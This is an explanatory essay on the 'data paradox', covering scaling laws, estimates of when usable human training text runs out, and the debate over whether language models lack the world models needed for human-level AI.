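# The data paradox and world modelling as barriers to human-level AI

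## What the data paradox and a world model are

The data paradox is the claim that AI models need richer information about the world just as their cheapest source of it, good human text, runs short. Language systems have improved largely because developers trained them on more human writing, but people produce good writing far more slowly than developers add computing power. Many researchers also hold that a machine with human-level ability would need a *world model*, an internal model of how the world behaves. Text may teach such a model poorly, and more suitable data is scarcer than text. The problem is a practical constraint rather than a strict logical paradox, and its severity depends on the quantities involved and on how "world model" is defined.

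### Why more computing power calls for more text

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word. Most of its training happens in the first stage, pretraining, in which the model guesses what comes next in a passage. When a guess is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers in the model, called parameters, and the cycle repeats billions of times, as WBUR's *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* (2025) describes. Because the text already contains the right answers, developers need only more text, not human labels.

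Developers track a quantity called the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. It falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a formula fitted to that fall is a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

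L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

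Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit had stopped too early, and re-estimated E as about 1.82, A as about 482, B as about 2,085, α as about 0.348 and β as about 0.366. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula then gives a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.13. Hoffmann's team used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are about 0.08 each, so the total is lower, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

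If the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, the size penalty shrinks to zero but the data penalty stays the same. Halving the data penalty takes between six and seven times as many tokens.

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to balance model size against the amount of data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter as the budget grows, because α and β are nearly equal. A hundred times the compute therefore calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

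Hoffmann and colleagues set out to correct earlier advice that a tenfold increase in compute budget needed only 1.8 times the tokens. Under the newer law, it needs about 3.2 times. Developers often use even more tokens than that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes deliberate overtraining, in which a developer uses far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

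The constants deserve some caution because Hoffmann's own version of the fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team used 20, and no one published the correction for two years. The formula also assumes that the model never runs out of fresh text, and D counts tokens regardless of their content.

### From Craik's small-scale model to a formula

The idea of a world model predates the computers that now run such models. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of outside reality and of its own possible actions, which lets a person try out an action mentally before taking it.

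*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese adaptation of an English feature, opens with someone's elbow knocking a glass off a table. Asked what happens, a chatbot explains potential energy and stress waves, while a child of five or six says that the glass broke. Both answers are right, so the contrast proves little by itself. The example is more useful for separating three questions that people often conflate when they use the word "predict". *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

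- **Prediction.** The glass is tipping over the edge. What comes next? Anyone who has seen enough glasses fall can answer, with no idea of why they break.
- **The effect of an action.** What happens if I reach for it? Having watched is not enough here. People lunge at glasses that are already falling, so in recordings a lunging hand often goes with a broken glass. A system that learned only this association could conclude that lunging breaks glasses.
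- **The counterfactual.** The glass has broken on the tiles. Would it have broken on a carpet? To answer, one has to hold fixed this glass and this fall, change the floor, and run the event again.

Modern definitions put the action into the formula. They describe a world model as an estimate of

p(next state | present state, action)

that is, the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and what the agent does. For the glass, the state includes its position, its speed, its thickness and the hardness of the floor. The actions might be to grab it, to put a foot under it or to leave it alone. An agent with such a model can run each option forward, feed the predicted state back in to see one step further, and pick the action that ends best. Researchers call a model of this kind action-conditioned. A model that gives only the likeliest continuation of a video lacks the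 action term, however good its pictures look.

Real agents never see the whole state, a difficulty the formula leaves out. A camera shows the glass but not whether it is toughened, so the agent must form a belief about the state from what it has observed so far. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes this limit in its account. The limit is especially important for counterfactuals because, before replaying the fall, the agent must infer from the actual breakage how fragile the glass was.

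World models are an old idea in AI. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to early work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a control system an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. A 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea for modern neural networks, and Fortune (2026) traces many of today's projects to it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, unimpressed by talk of a breakthrough, told IBM in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that "AI has been using world models since the 1950s."

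### Decodable and coherent

Much of the disagreement over whether language models already have world models comes from two meanings of the term, neither of which requires the action formula.

In the weaker sense, a network has a *decodable* world model if one can read the state of the world from its internal activity. For example, when a language model is halfway through a story about the glass, the state is decodable if a simple function of the model's activity reliably shows whether the glass is now on the table, on the floor or in pieces. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this into precise criteria. The function must be simple, because a complicated one could compute the state itself even if the network had not. It must also fail on the raw input, since otherwise the world model was already in the data and the network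 did not learn it. The paper leaves the effects of actions to later work.

In the stronger sense, a network has a *coherent* world model if all its predictions fit one consistent account of the world's states and rules. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives a formal version, in which the right output depends only on the state that the input corresponds to. For example, if a story about a cat and a story about an elbow both end with the same glass in pieces on the same tiles, a coherent model must predict the same result in both when someone tries to pour water into the glass. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives an everyday example of failure from a generated video, in which a dog runs behind a love seat, its collar vanishes, and the love seat becomes a sofa.

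A system can have a world model in one sense but not the other. A network might hold a readable record of where the glass is but not use it when predicting. Good predictions also need not come from a model. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could play back every position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything we would call a model of the game. But a table works there only because tic-tac-toe has so few positions, whereas nobody could list every way a glass can fall.

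### The argument in four premises

No one owns the phrase "data paradox", and it has no settled definition. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?*, use it as a heading, but for a narrower problem: developers short of real data need data that models generate, and repeated training on such data can degrade the models. Their next heading is "World Modeling", and they do not join the two into one argument. An earlier relative appears in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), which holds that a need for huge training sets conflicts with the very idea of general intelligence, since no one can collect such a set for every task. The broader argument runs like this:

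1. AI progress has depended on good data, above all human text.
2. The supply of that data grows slowly.
3. Human-level ability needs a world model.
4. The data that would teach a world model, above all records of actions with their consequences, is scarce or costly.

If all four premises hold, developers who carry on as before should expect progress towards human-level AI to slow, and perhaps to stall. However, the argument also relies on an unstated assumption that text does not already teach an adequate world model. This assumption connects the first two premises, which concern text, to the last two, which do not. If text does teach an adequate world model, the fourth premise adds little to the argument, and the remaining problem is an ordinary shortage of text.

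Each premise has critics. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* disputes the first. It accepts that training data cannot keep growing exponentially, but treats software progress as the ability to get the same results from less data and less compute. People are a precedent, since they write about as well as ChatGPT after reading far less, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes. This suggests that the need for so much text comes from the current method rather than from intelligence itself, though it does not show what a better method would be.

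The second premise rests on estimates that usable web text grows by less than 10% a year while training sets more than double. One such estimate appears in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025). Critics of this premise mostly answer that models can make or gather new data themselves.

The third has the support of three of the field's leading figures, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, who all think world models are essential, according to Quanta Magazine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposing view in 1991, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Suwandi sets out to answer this argument in *No World Model, No General AI*. On Brooks's view, a robot need not simulate the falling glass, because it can keep looking at the glass and moving its hand.

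The evidence on the fourth premise is changing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* predicts that no foreseeable fleet of machines will record manipulation on the scale of the internet, and Oh notes that practice in the real world can be costly, slow or unsafe. Lorica had written that robots lacked an internet of physical experience, but a year later, in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (2026), finds that contrast less clear. One company reports training on more than a million hours of human video. Another project turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of data that robots can use. Both needed elaborate processing, so the data may be plentiful but still expensive.

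A good world model can generate training data, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo, a program that became superhuman partly by learning from games generated from those rules. A world model is hard to get, according to the fourth premise, but having one would ease the data shortage in the second. Modelling a kitchen would first require data, though, because its rules aren't already written down as Go's were.

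### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean a shortage of at least three things: quantity, which is how much data of a known kind exists; quality, which is how well the data demonstrates a skill; and coverage, which is whether the data shows the skill at all. Ten million sentences in which a glass falls and shatters are a large quantity of rather poor data about falling glasses. A careful account of how cracks spread through glass is much shorter but better in quality. Neither covers how hard to grip a wet glass to catch it without crushing it.

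The scaling law measures only the quantity of data. Quality affects the law's constants, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with better data. The law does not account for coverage. A model whose loss fell to E would predict text perfectly but could still be wrong about things people never write down. The gap is worst for rare events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training set, and more of the same data would not add them.

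### What "human-level" includes

The terms for the goal are also loosely defined. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente list several, including artificial general intelligence (AGI) and human-level intelligence, find no consensus on any of them, and coin a neutral term. For the data paradox, the main question is whether the goal includes physical skill.

If human-level AI covers only mental work, such as programming, accounting or mathematics, the consequences of some relevant actions are easy to record, because a computer can run a program and report at once whether it worked. The fourth premise is then weak, and the argument has to rest on the shortage of text and on whether reasoning itself needs a world model. LeCun thinks it does, since he cannot picture an intelligent agent that does not foresee the results of its own actions. A broader definition would also require physical skills, such as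 clearing the table without breaking the glass. An essay in The Gradient insists on a definition of this kind, which includes movement and physical reasoning. The fourth premise then applies in full, but the conclusion may be only that capable robots will arrive later than capable software.

The field is divided among three positions. The first is that the shortage of good text will by itself slow AI progress well short of human level. The second is that language models lack the world model that human-level AI needs, and that more text would not supply it. The third is that present methods can get AI past both barriers with the help of machine-made data, practice on checkable tasks and continued growth in computing power. Someone could hold the second position without the first, for example by believing that text is plentiful but irrelevant to the problem. The third position is also compatible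 with a shortage of text. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that if data generation and simulation can grow along with computing power, scarce data may slow progress without being a fundamental obstacle.

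## The case that good training text is running out

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining would end in its current form. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. His prediction drew attention because he had helped to establish that bigger models trained on more text get better. He did not estimate how much text was left or when developers would run out.

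The best-known estimate comes from the research institute Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the stock of public human text with the growth of training sets. Its 2024 revision gives 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use about as much text as the public web can usefully supply. Developers could reuse that text to train the next model, but they could no longer add more of it to make the training set larger.

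### Counting the text

The team estimated the size of Google's index from 100 words. They measured how common each word is in a large sample of web text, then looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on 1% of sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The 100 words gave scattered answers, with a median of 250 billion and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The length of a page came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, where the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so:

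250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's own median is 510 trillion. The team's simulation drew each input from a range, and the difference probably arises because some ranges extend further on the side that raises the total. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of the web is too low in quality to train on. From experiments with heavier and lighter filtering, the team judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. Models also improve when trained on the same text several times, which the team treats as multiplying the stock by up to 5. With mid-range values of 20% for quality and 3.9 for repetition, the adjusted stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens.

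The two corrections nearly cancel, so the "effective" stock is close to the raw one. In a summary of the revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Without repetition, it would be only about 100 trillion.

As a check, the team also estimated the stock of text from the number of internet users. They estimated that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that figure to the number of users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, but it includes text that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper limit on the public stock.

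### When training sets catch up

For the demand side, the team fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets grew 2.4 times a year, and the largest at the time of the revision held around 10 trillion tokens. The number of years, t, until they reach 400 trillion solves

10 × 2.4^t = 400, so t = ln 40 / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years

which from 2024 leads to 2028.

A second projection starts from computing power. If a training run uses C operations and the developer follows Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best amount of data is D = √(20C/6). For a run of 5 × 10^28 operations, this also comes to about 400 trillion tokens. The team weighted the two projections equally and got an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when the text runs out.

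Because demand grows exponentially, large errors in the estimated stock of text change the projected exhaustion date only a little. Doubling the stock delays it by less than ten months, and Villalobos told Nature that ten times as much data would delay it by only around three years. The growth rate of demand matters more. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.0 times a year, and at those rates a stock of 400 trillion tokens would run out in 2030 and 2027, respectively.

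Text runs out sooner if developers overtrain their models, which means using more tokens per parameter than usual. With the same computing power, training at five times the usual ratio takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and the stock runs out in 2027. Training at a hundred times the usual ratio takes ten times as much text, and the stock runs out in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues included this extreme case because it can be the profitable choice for a model that many people use.

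### The forecast against later models

The 2025 date has passed, and no developer has announced a training set of 300 trillion tokens. The forecast's main projection rises from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, and the last comes from the developer's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model (developer) | Published | Training tokens, trillions | Forecast line for that year |
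|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 15 | 10 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | 24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 16 | 24 |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 33 | 58 |

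The trend held until the spring of 2025. Qwen3 used 2.4 times as much text as Llama 3 had a year earlier, exactly the forecast rate. After that, the disclosed figures stop rising. DeepSeek more than doubled its training set between its third and fourth versions, but this took roughly a year and a half, a growth rate closer to 1.7 times a year. Its total for 2026 is a little over half the forecast amount.

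This is thin evidence of a slowdown, because it rests on one model from 2026 and the table covers mainly companies that release their models for others to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish such totals for their leading systems. Epoch AI's list does give 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but that number appears to be calculated from estimated computing power rather than disclosed by OpenAI. A smaller model in the same family, released the same day, is listed at 23 trillion. The totals also mix different kinds of data. Llama 4's 30 trillion tokens include images, and a total may not show how many tokens were repeats or were generated by another model.

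Epoch AI's later estimates of how fast training sets grow are higher than the forecast's. The page with the list gives 3.7 times a year for language models, and a 2025 report gives 2.7 times for recent general-purpose systems. At 3.7 times a year, training sets would have reached the size of the available stock of text around the end of 2026. The models since Qwen3 with disclosed training set sizes do not support a rate that high.

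### Too little text or too few chips

If training sets have stopped growing, possible reasons include a shortage of chips as well as a shortage of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* sets out the chip explanation for GPT-5. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times as much computing power as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 pretraining operations, but Epoch estimates that it used less computing power than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

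Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 operations would have used around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to answer users and run experiments. Researchers had also found that further training in reasoning, after pretraining, gave similar gains at a small fraction of the cost. On this account, OpenAI paused the scaling of pretraining because of cost and would have done so even with unlimited text. Josh You expects no new pretraining run of that size before 2027.

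Transformer's explanation fits GPT-5 well, but it does not show that text is plentiful, because a company that lacks the chips for a larger training run never finds out whether it has enough text for one. A better test, from Villalobos and colleagues, is how AI companies divide their spending between computing power and data. The companies spend far more on computing power, and the team would expect that to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

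DeepSeek's figures give the best support for an early shortage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. By the usual formula, its pretraining took about 10^25 operations. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, fifty times as many. A developer who used that much computing power and overtrained to the same degree as DeepSeek would need about 230 trillion tokens, roughly seven times as much text as DeepSeek used. That would take up most of the effective stock years before 2028.

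The comparison is rough because Hoffmann's rule describes models that use all their parameters on every token, some of Grok 4's total probably went to later stages of training, and developers usually overtrain their largest models less. Still, the comparison shows that the date depends heavily on a choice that the leading companies do not disclose.

DeepSeek also trained V4-Flash, a much smaller model that uses 13 billion parameters per token, on 32 trillion tokens. Under the ratio rule, the larger model would have trained on nearly four times as much text as the smaller one, but DeepSeek used almost the same amount for both. Perhaps DeepSeek had no more text it considered good enough, or perhaps it was easier to prepare one collection and use it twice.

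### Websites that shut out crawlers

The forecast counts all public text as available, but website owners are restricting access to more of it. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads a volunteer group that audits training data. In 2024 he and his colleagues examined three widely used collections of cleaned web text. Nature reports that, among the best and most-used sources, the share of tokens closed to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% a year later.

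Losing even a third of the whole stock would bring the forecast date forward by less than six months. The effect on quality could be more serious, because the sources being closed are the ones developers value most. But companies keep the copies they already hold, so a new block mainly cuts them off from what people write next. Models would therefore contain less information about recent events before developers ran short of text in general.

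Courts could restrict access further. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital followed in April 2024. OpenAI says the Times's case has no merit, and defenders of training on public writing argue that a model may learn from it as a person does. If publishers win payment, text will cost more but won't become scarcer. Longpre expects academics to suffer most, since they cannot afford licensing deals.

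### Private messages, pictures and video

The most obvious objection is that people write a great deal outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging services hold about the same amount. They reach the first figure by estimating the amount of text on each of four platforms, dividing each estimate by that platform's share of web traffic, and averaging the results. Those results range from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook, so the average is reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

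The estimate for messages is based on 100 billion messages a day on Meta's services and 4.5 tokens per message. The second figure seems wrong. The average message in the cited source has 5.66 words, which is about 7 tokens at 0.8 words per token, so the true total would be roughly 50% higher.

The team calculates that using all the private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also doubt that anyone could use it all, because users sent it without expecting it to train AI, much of it is worse than ordinary web text, and competing companies own separate parts. A company can still train on what its own users produce. Nature reports that several social-media firms do so, while the video-meeting service Zoom rules it out in its terms.

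Paying people to write more would help even less. The team calculates that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Pictures and video are harder to dismiss. To compare them with text, the team assumes that one image carries as much useful information as about 30 tokens, a compromise between a study that found at least three and image-reading models that use hundreds. On that assumption, ten years of the world's photographs come to about 300 trillion tokens. The paper lists 1,350 trillion for video.

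The team's video figure does not follow from the method it describes. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or nearly a trillion seconds a year, and YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic. If the rest of the internet's traffic carried video at the same rate, ten years of it at 30 tokens a second would give around 4,000 trillion tokens. The listed figure matches a rate of 10 tokens a second. If the larger number is right, and developers could filter and repeat pictures and video as they do text, these sources would together postpone the crossing by about two and a half years instead of just over one and a half.

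Converting video into an equivalent number of text tokens is mostly guesswork. The team suggests that nearly all the useful content of a video may lie in its spoken words, which amount to four or five tokens a second at most. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict text better, but for a system that has to learn how objects move, the pictures may be the valuable part, and a count of text tokens would not measure their value. Video is also far easier to make than text. If every camera sensor produced in 2020 recorded for a year, the result would be a thousand times the existing stock.

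### How firm the estimate is

In 2022 the same team predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, but they later moved the date to 2028. They had counted about 10 trillion tokens of it, assuming that good data was roughly half books, papers and other curated writing. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could beat curated collections as training data, which raised the estimated supply fivefold. The finding that models can be trained on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

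Both changes came from better ways of using existing text. A similar discovery could move the date again, though probably not by many years.

The first revision was possible because the forecast has no firm definition of quality. The team calls its own definition "fairly vague". It counts one dataset as better than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model. By that definition, nobody can tell how good a text is until they have trained a model on it, and the answer may differ between a coding model and a conversational one. Human authorship doesn't guarantee quality either. "There's low-quality human data," OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in 2024, in remarks PBS reported alongside the forecast. The range of 10% to 40% therefore reflects the filters of the time, and a stricter standard would make the shortage of good text more urgent than the headline date implies.

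The evidence on the growth of the web is weak too. Google's index shows no clear growth over a decade, although the number of internet users rose every year. Dead links may cancel out new pages, Google may cap the size of its index, or the method may miss growth outside the English-speaking world. Internet traffic grew 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people watching and reading rather than writing. The team settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year. This is one of the less important uncertainties, because if the web grew 20% a year instead of 10%, the stock after ten years would be about 2.4 times larger, and training sets grow by that much in a year.

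### What happens when the text is used up

Villalobos and colleagues expect AI progress to continue after training sets reach the size of the stock, because developers can keep enlarging models without adding text. They calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power under normal conditions, but would require a hundred to a thousand times more actual computing. Progress would gradually slow over three to six years and then level off.

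The scaling law also suggests that models have already gained much of the benefit of more text. With Besiroglu's constants, the loss due to limited data is about 0.024 at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens and about 0.010 at 300 trillion. The difference is roughly half the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. This weakens both the case that a shortage would be a disaster and the hope that more text of the same kind will bring models to human level. Both conclusions extrapolate the law far beyond the training runs used to fit it.

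Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic about data than the 2028 date might suggest. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times the computing power of those in 2025. With Grok 4 as the starting point, training such a model at Hoffmann's ratio would take about 1,300 trillion tokens, several times the effective stock of public text. The report accepts that human text may run short by then, but considers the problem surmountable with images, video and training data that models generate as they practise reasoning.

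In its view, computing power is the tighter limit for general-purpose models. It also expects specialist data, which lets a model train on particular high-value problems, to become more valuable. The 2028 forecast does not cover such data. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine which skills matter most or which datasets would teach them, and suggest that doing so could reveal critical gaps.

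## The case that language models lack the world model human-level AI needs

Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that no amount of extra text would bring AI to human level. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that proposed building AI around a learned world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* bases the proposal on the idea that animals learn a great deal by watching the world and trying very few things. Their common sense may consist of the models they build this way, which they use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible.

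LeCun often points to the gap between what machines can do with words and with objects. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) said that any 10-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in one attempt and any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, while no robot or car could match them. He made much the same comparison in Seoul in October 2026 (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). The teenager already has 17 years of experience, which LeCun thinks built a world model. But clumsy robot hands, or too few recordings of skilled movement, could also explain the gap.

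Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, reached a similar conclusion through her work on computer vision. Li (2025), in *From Words to Worlds*, calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". She thinks models trained on pictures as well as text still fall far short. She writes that they rarely beat chance at judging distance, orientation and size, and that they cannot navigate mazes or predict basic physics. She gives no scores, and she was describing the models of late 2025.

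Li says a world model must generate worlds with consistent geometry and physics, accept many kinds of input, and output the next state of the world when given an action. LeCun agrees that a world model must predict the result of an action, but he rejects the requirement that it generate worlds. In his lecture, he recommends abandoning generative models because they have to predict every detail of a scene, including details that are irrelevant or unpredictable. He proposes that a model predict an abstract summary of the next state instead.

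Neither of them bases the argument on a shortage of raw data. Li writes that internet-scale collections of pictures and video already exist, and that the challenge is to extract spatial information from flat images. But she thinks progress in robotics depends on finding a scalable source of training data.

Some cognitive scientists are more guarded. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2023), Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and others distinguish knowledge of a language's rules and patterns from the ability to use it to reason and understand situations. They found the models of the time strong at the first and uneven at the second. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and David Krakauer, in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), leave open whether language models understand, and allow that a model might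 understand in a way unlike a person's.

### How much a child sees

LeCun argues that text is a poor source by comparing it with what a child sees. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, in its first four years. He multiplies this time by the rate at which the optic nerves carry data and compares the result with the amount of text used to train a language model. He gave one version of the calculation in his Harvard lecture and another in a later interview, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. In the table, a terabyte is a trillion bytes.

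| | Harvard lecture, 2024 | Later interview |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the optic nerves | 20 million bytes a second | 2 million bytes a second |
| Child's visual data by age four | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes | 20–30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes |
| Size of that text | 20 terabytes | 60–90 terabytes |
| Child's data divided by text | about 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

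In the lecture's version, a child has seen more data after 300 hours than a language model sees in training. With the later figures, the child doesn't pass the model until the age of two or three. Most of the change comes from the tenfold cut in the estimated data rate of the optic nerves, though larger training sets also contribute. LeCun concludes from both versions that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

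The obvious reply is that bytes measure storage rather than information. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in seven billion bytes at the later rate but learns almost nothing.

Text is redundant too, but probably less so. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model as good as Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.98, which converts to 2.9 bits per token. Such a model could in principle compress 30 trillion tokens into about 11 terabytes. The child's 115 terabytes contain more information than that only if they cannot be compressed more than about elevenfold. Streaming services routinely compress raw video more than a hundredfold, but the retina has already compressed the image before it reaches the optic nerve. Without knowing how much redundancy remains, nobody can tell from LeCun's figures whether the child or the model receives more information.

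LeCun accepted in a 2024 post that vision is more redundant than text, but argued that the redundancy helps, because a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its input can do so only if the parts are related.

People born blind are harder to reconcile with the calculation, because they receive almost none of the data it counts yet reason normally. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described one such child in *Language and Experience* (1985). When told to look up, she kept her head still and reached upward, because for her "looking" meant exploring with her hands. Her case shows that a person can learn about space without vision, but not that text would have been enough, since she could still move, touch things and feel the results.

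The amount of video is not the problem either, because by LeCun's figures, people upload as much to YouTube in half an hour as a child sees in four years.

LeCun's recent research focuses more on the training method than on the medium. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) tested how closely text models match an image model in which things they represent as similar. For about a thousand pictures with matching texts, they found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two models shared. A text model with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger, scored 0.154.

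The small model had learned to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same scene. On the same collection of texts, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach a score of about 0.11.

These results support LeCun's complaint that next-token prediction is inefficient. They fit less well with his claim that text is too poor a source, because the winning model used only text. However, the researchers had to know which descriptions belonged to the same scene. Agreement with the image model was also weak in absolute terms, since even the best text model shared fewer than two of its ten neighbours with it. Balestriero and LeCun add that their theory doesn't cover models that predict the effects of actions, which is what LeCun wants a world model to do.

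The comparison with a child still supports the point about coverage, because children learn some things that people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. That gap matters most if human-level AI includes physical skill.

### Compounding errors

LeCun's Harvard slides also give a formula intended to show that language models are "doomed":

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Here n is the number of tokens in an answer, and e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer is correct 0.7% of the time. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

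The argument depends heavily on what counts as an error. The slide shows the correct answers as a small tree inside the tree of all possible token sequences, and an answer that leaves the small tree never returns. An answer in which the model makes a slip and then corrects it therefore never left the small tree. If e covers only errors the model can't recover from, the formula is hard to dispute, but 1% is far too high for models that write coherent pages. If e covers every slip, 1% may be realistic, but the formula then gives the probability of an answer with no slips, which is much lower than the probability of a correct answer.

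Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens differ in importance. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. They call these "key tokens" and argue that grammar and nearby words make the rest almost entirely predictable. If a 500-token answer has 45 key tokens and the model errs only on those, at a rate of 1%, it has a 64% chance of success.

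This slows the decay, but it is still exponential. If 9% of tokens are key however long the answer is, an answer of 5,000 tokens has 450 key tokens, and its chance of success falls to about 1%. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

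They also point to majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and keeps the most common answer. This raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. They take the gain as evidence against LeCun's formula, but voting would help even if the formula were right, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones are the same. The gain does show that developers can recover from many errors without redesigning the model. Voting fails when the model lacks a fact, because the model then makes the same mistake every time.

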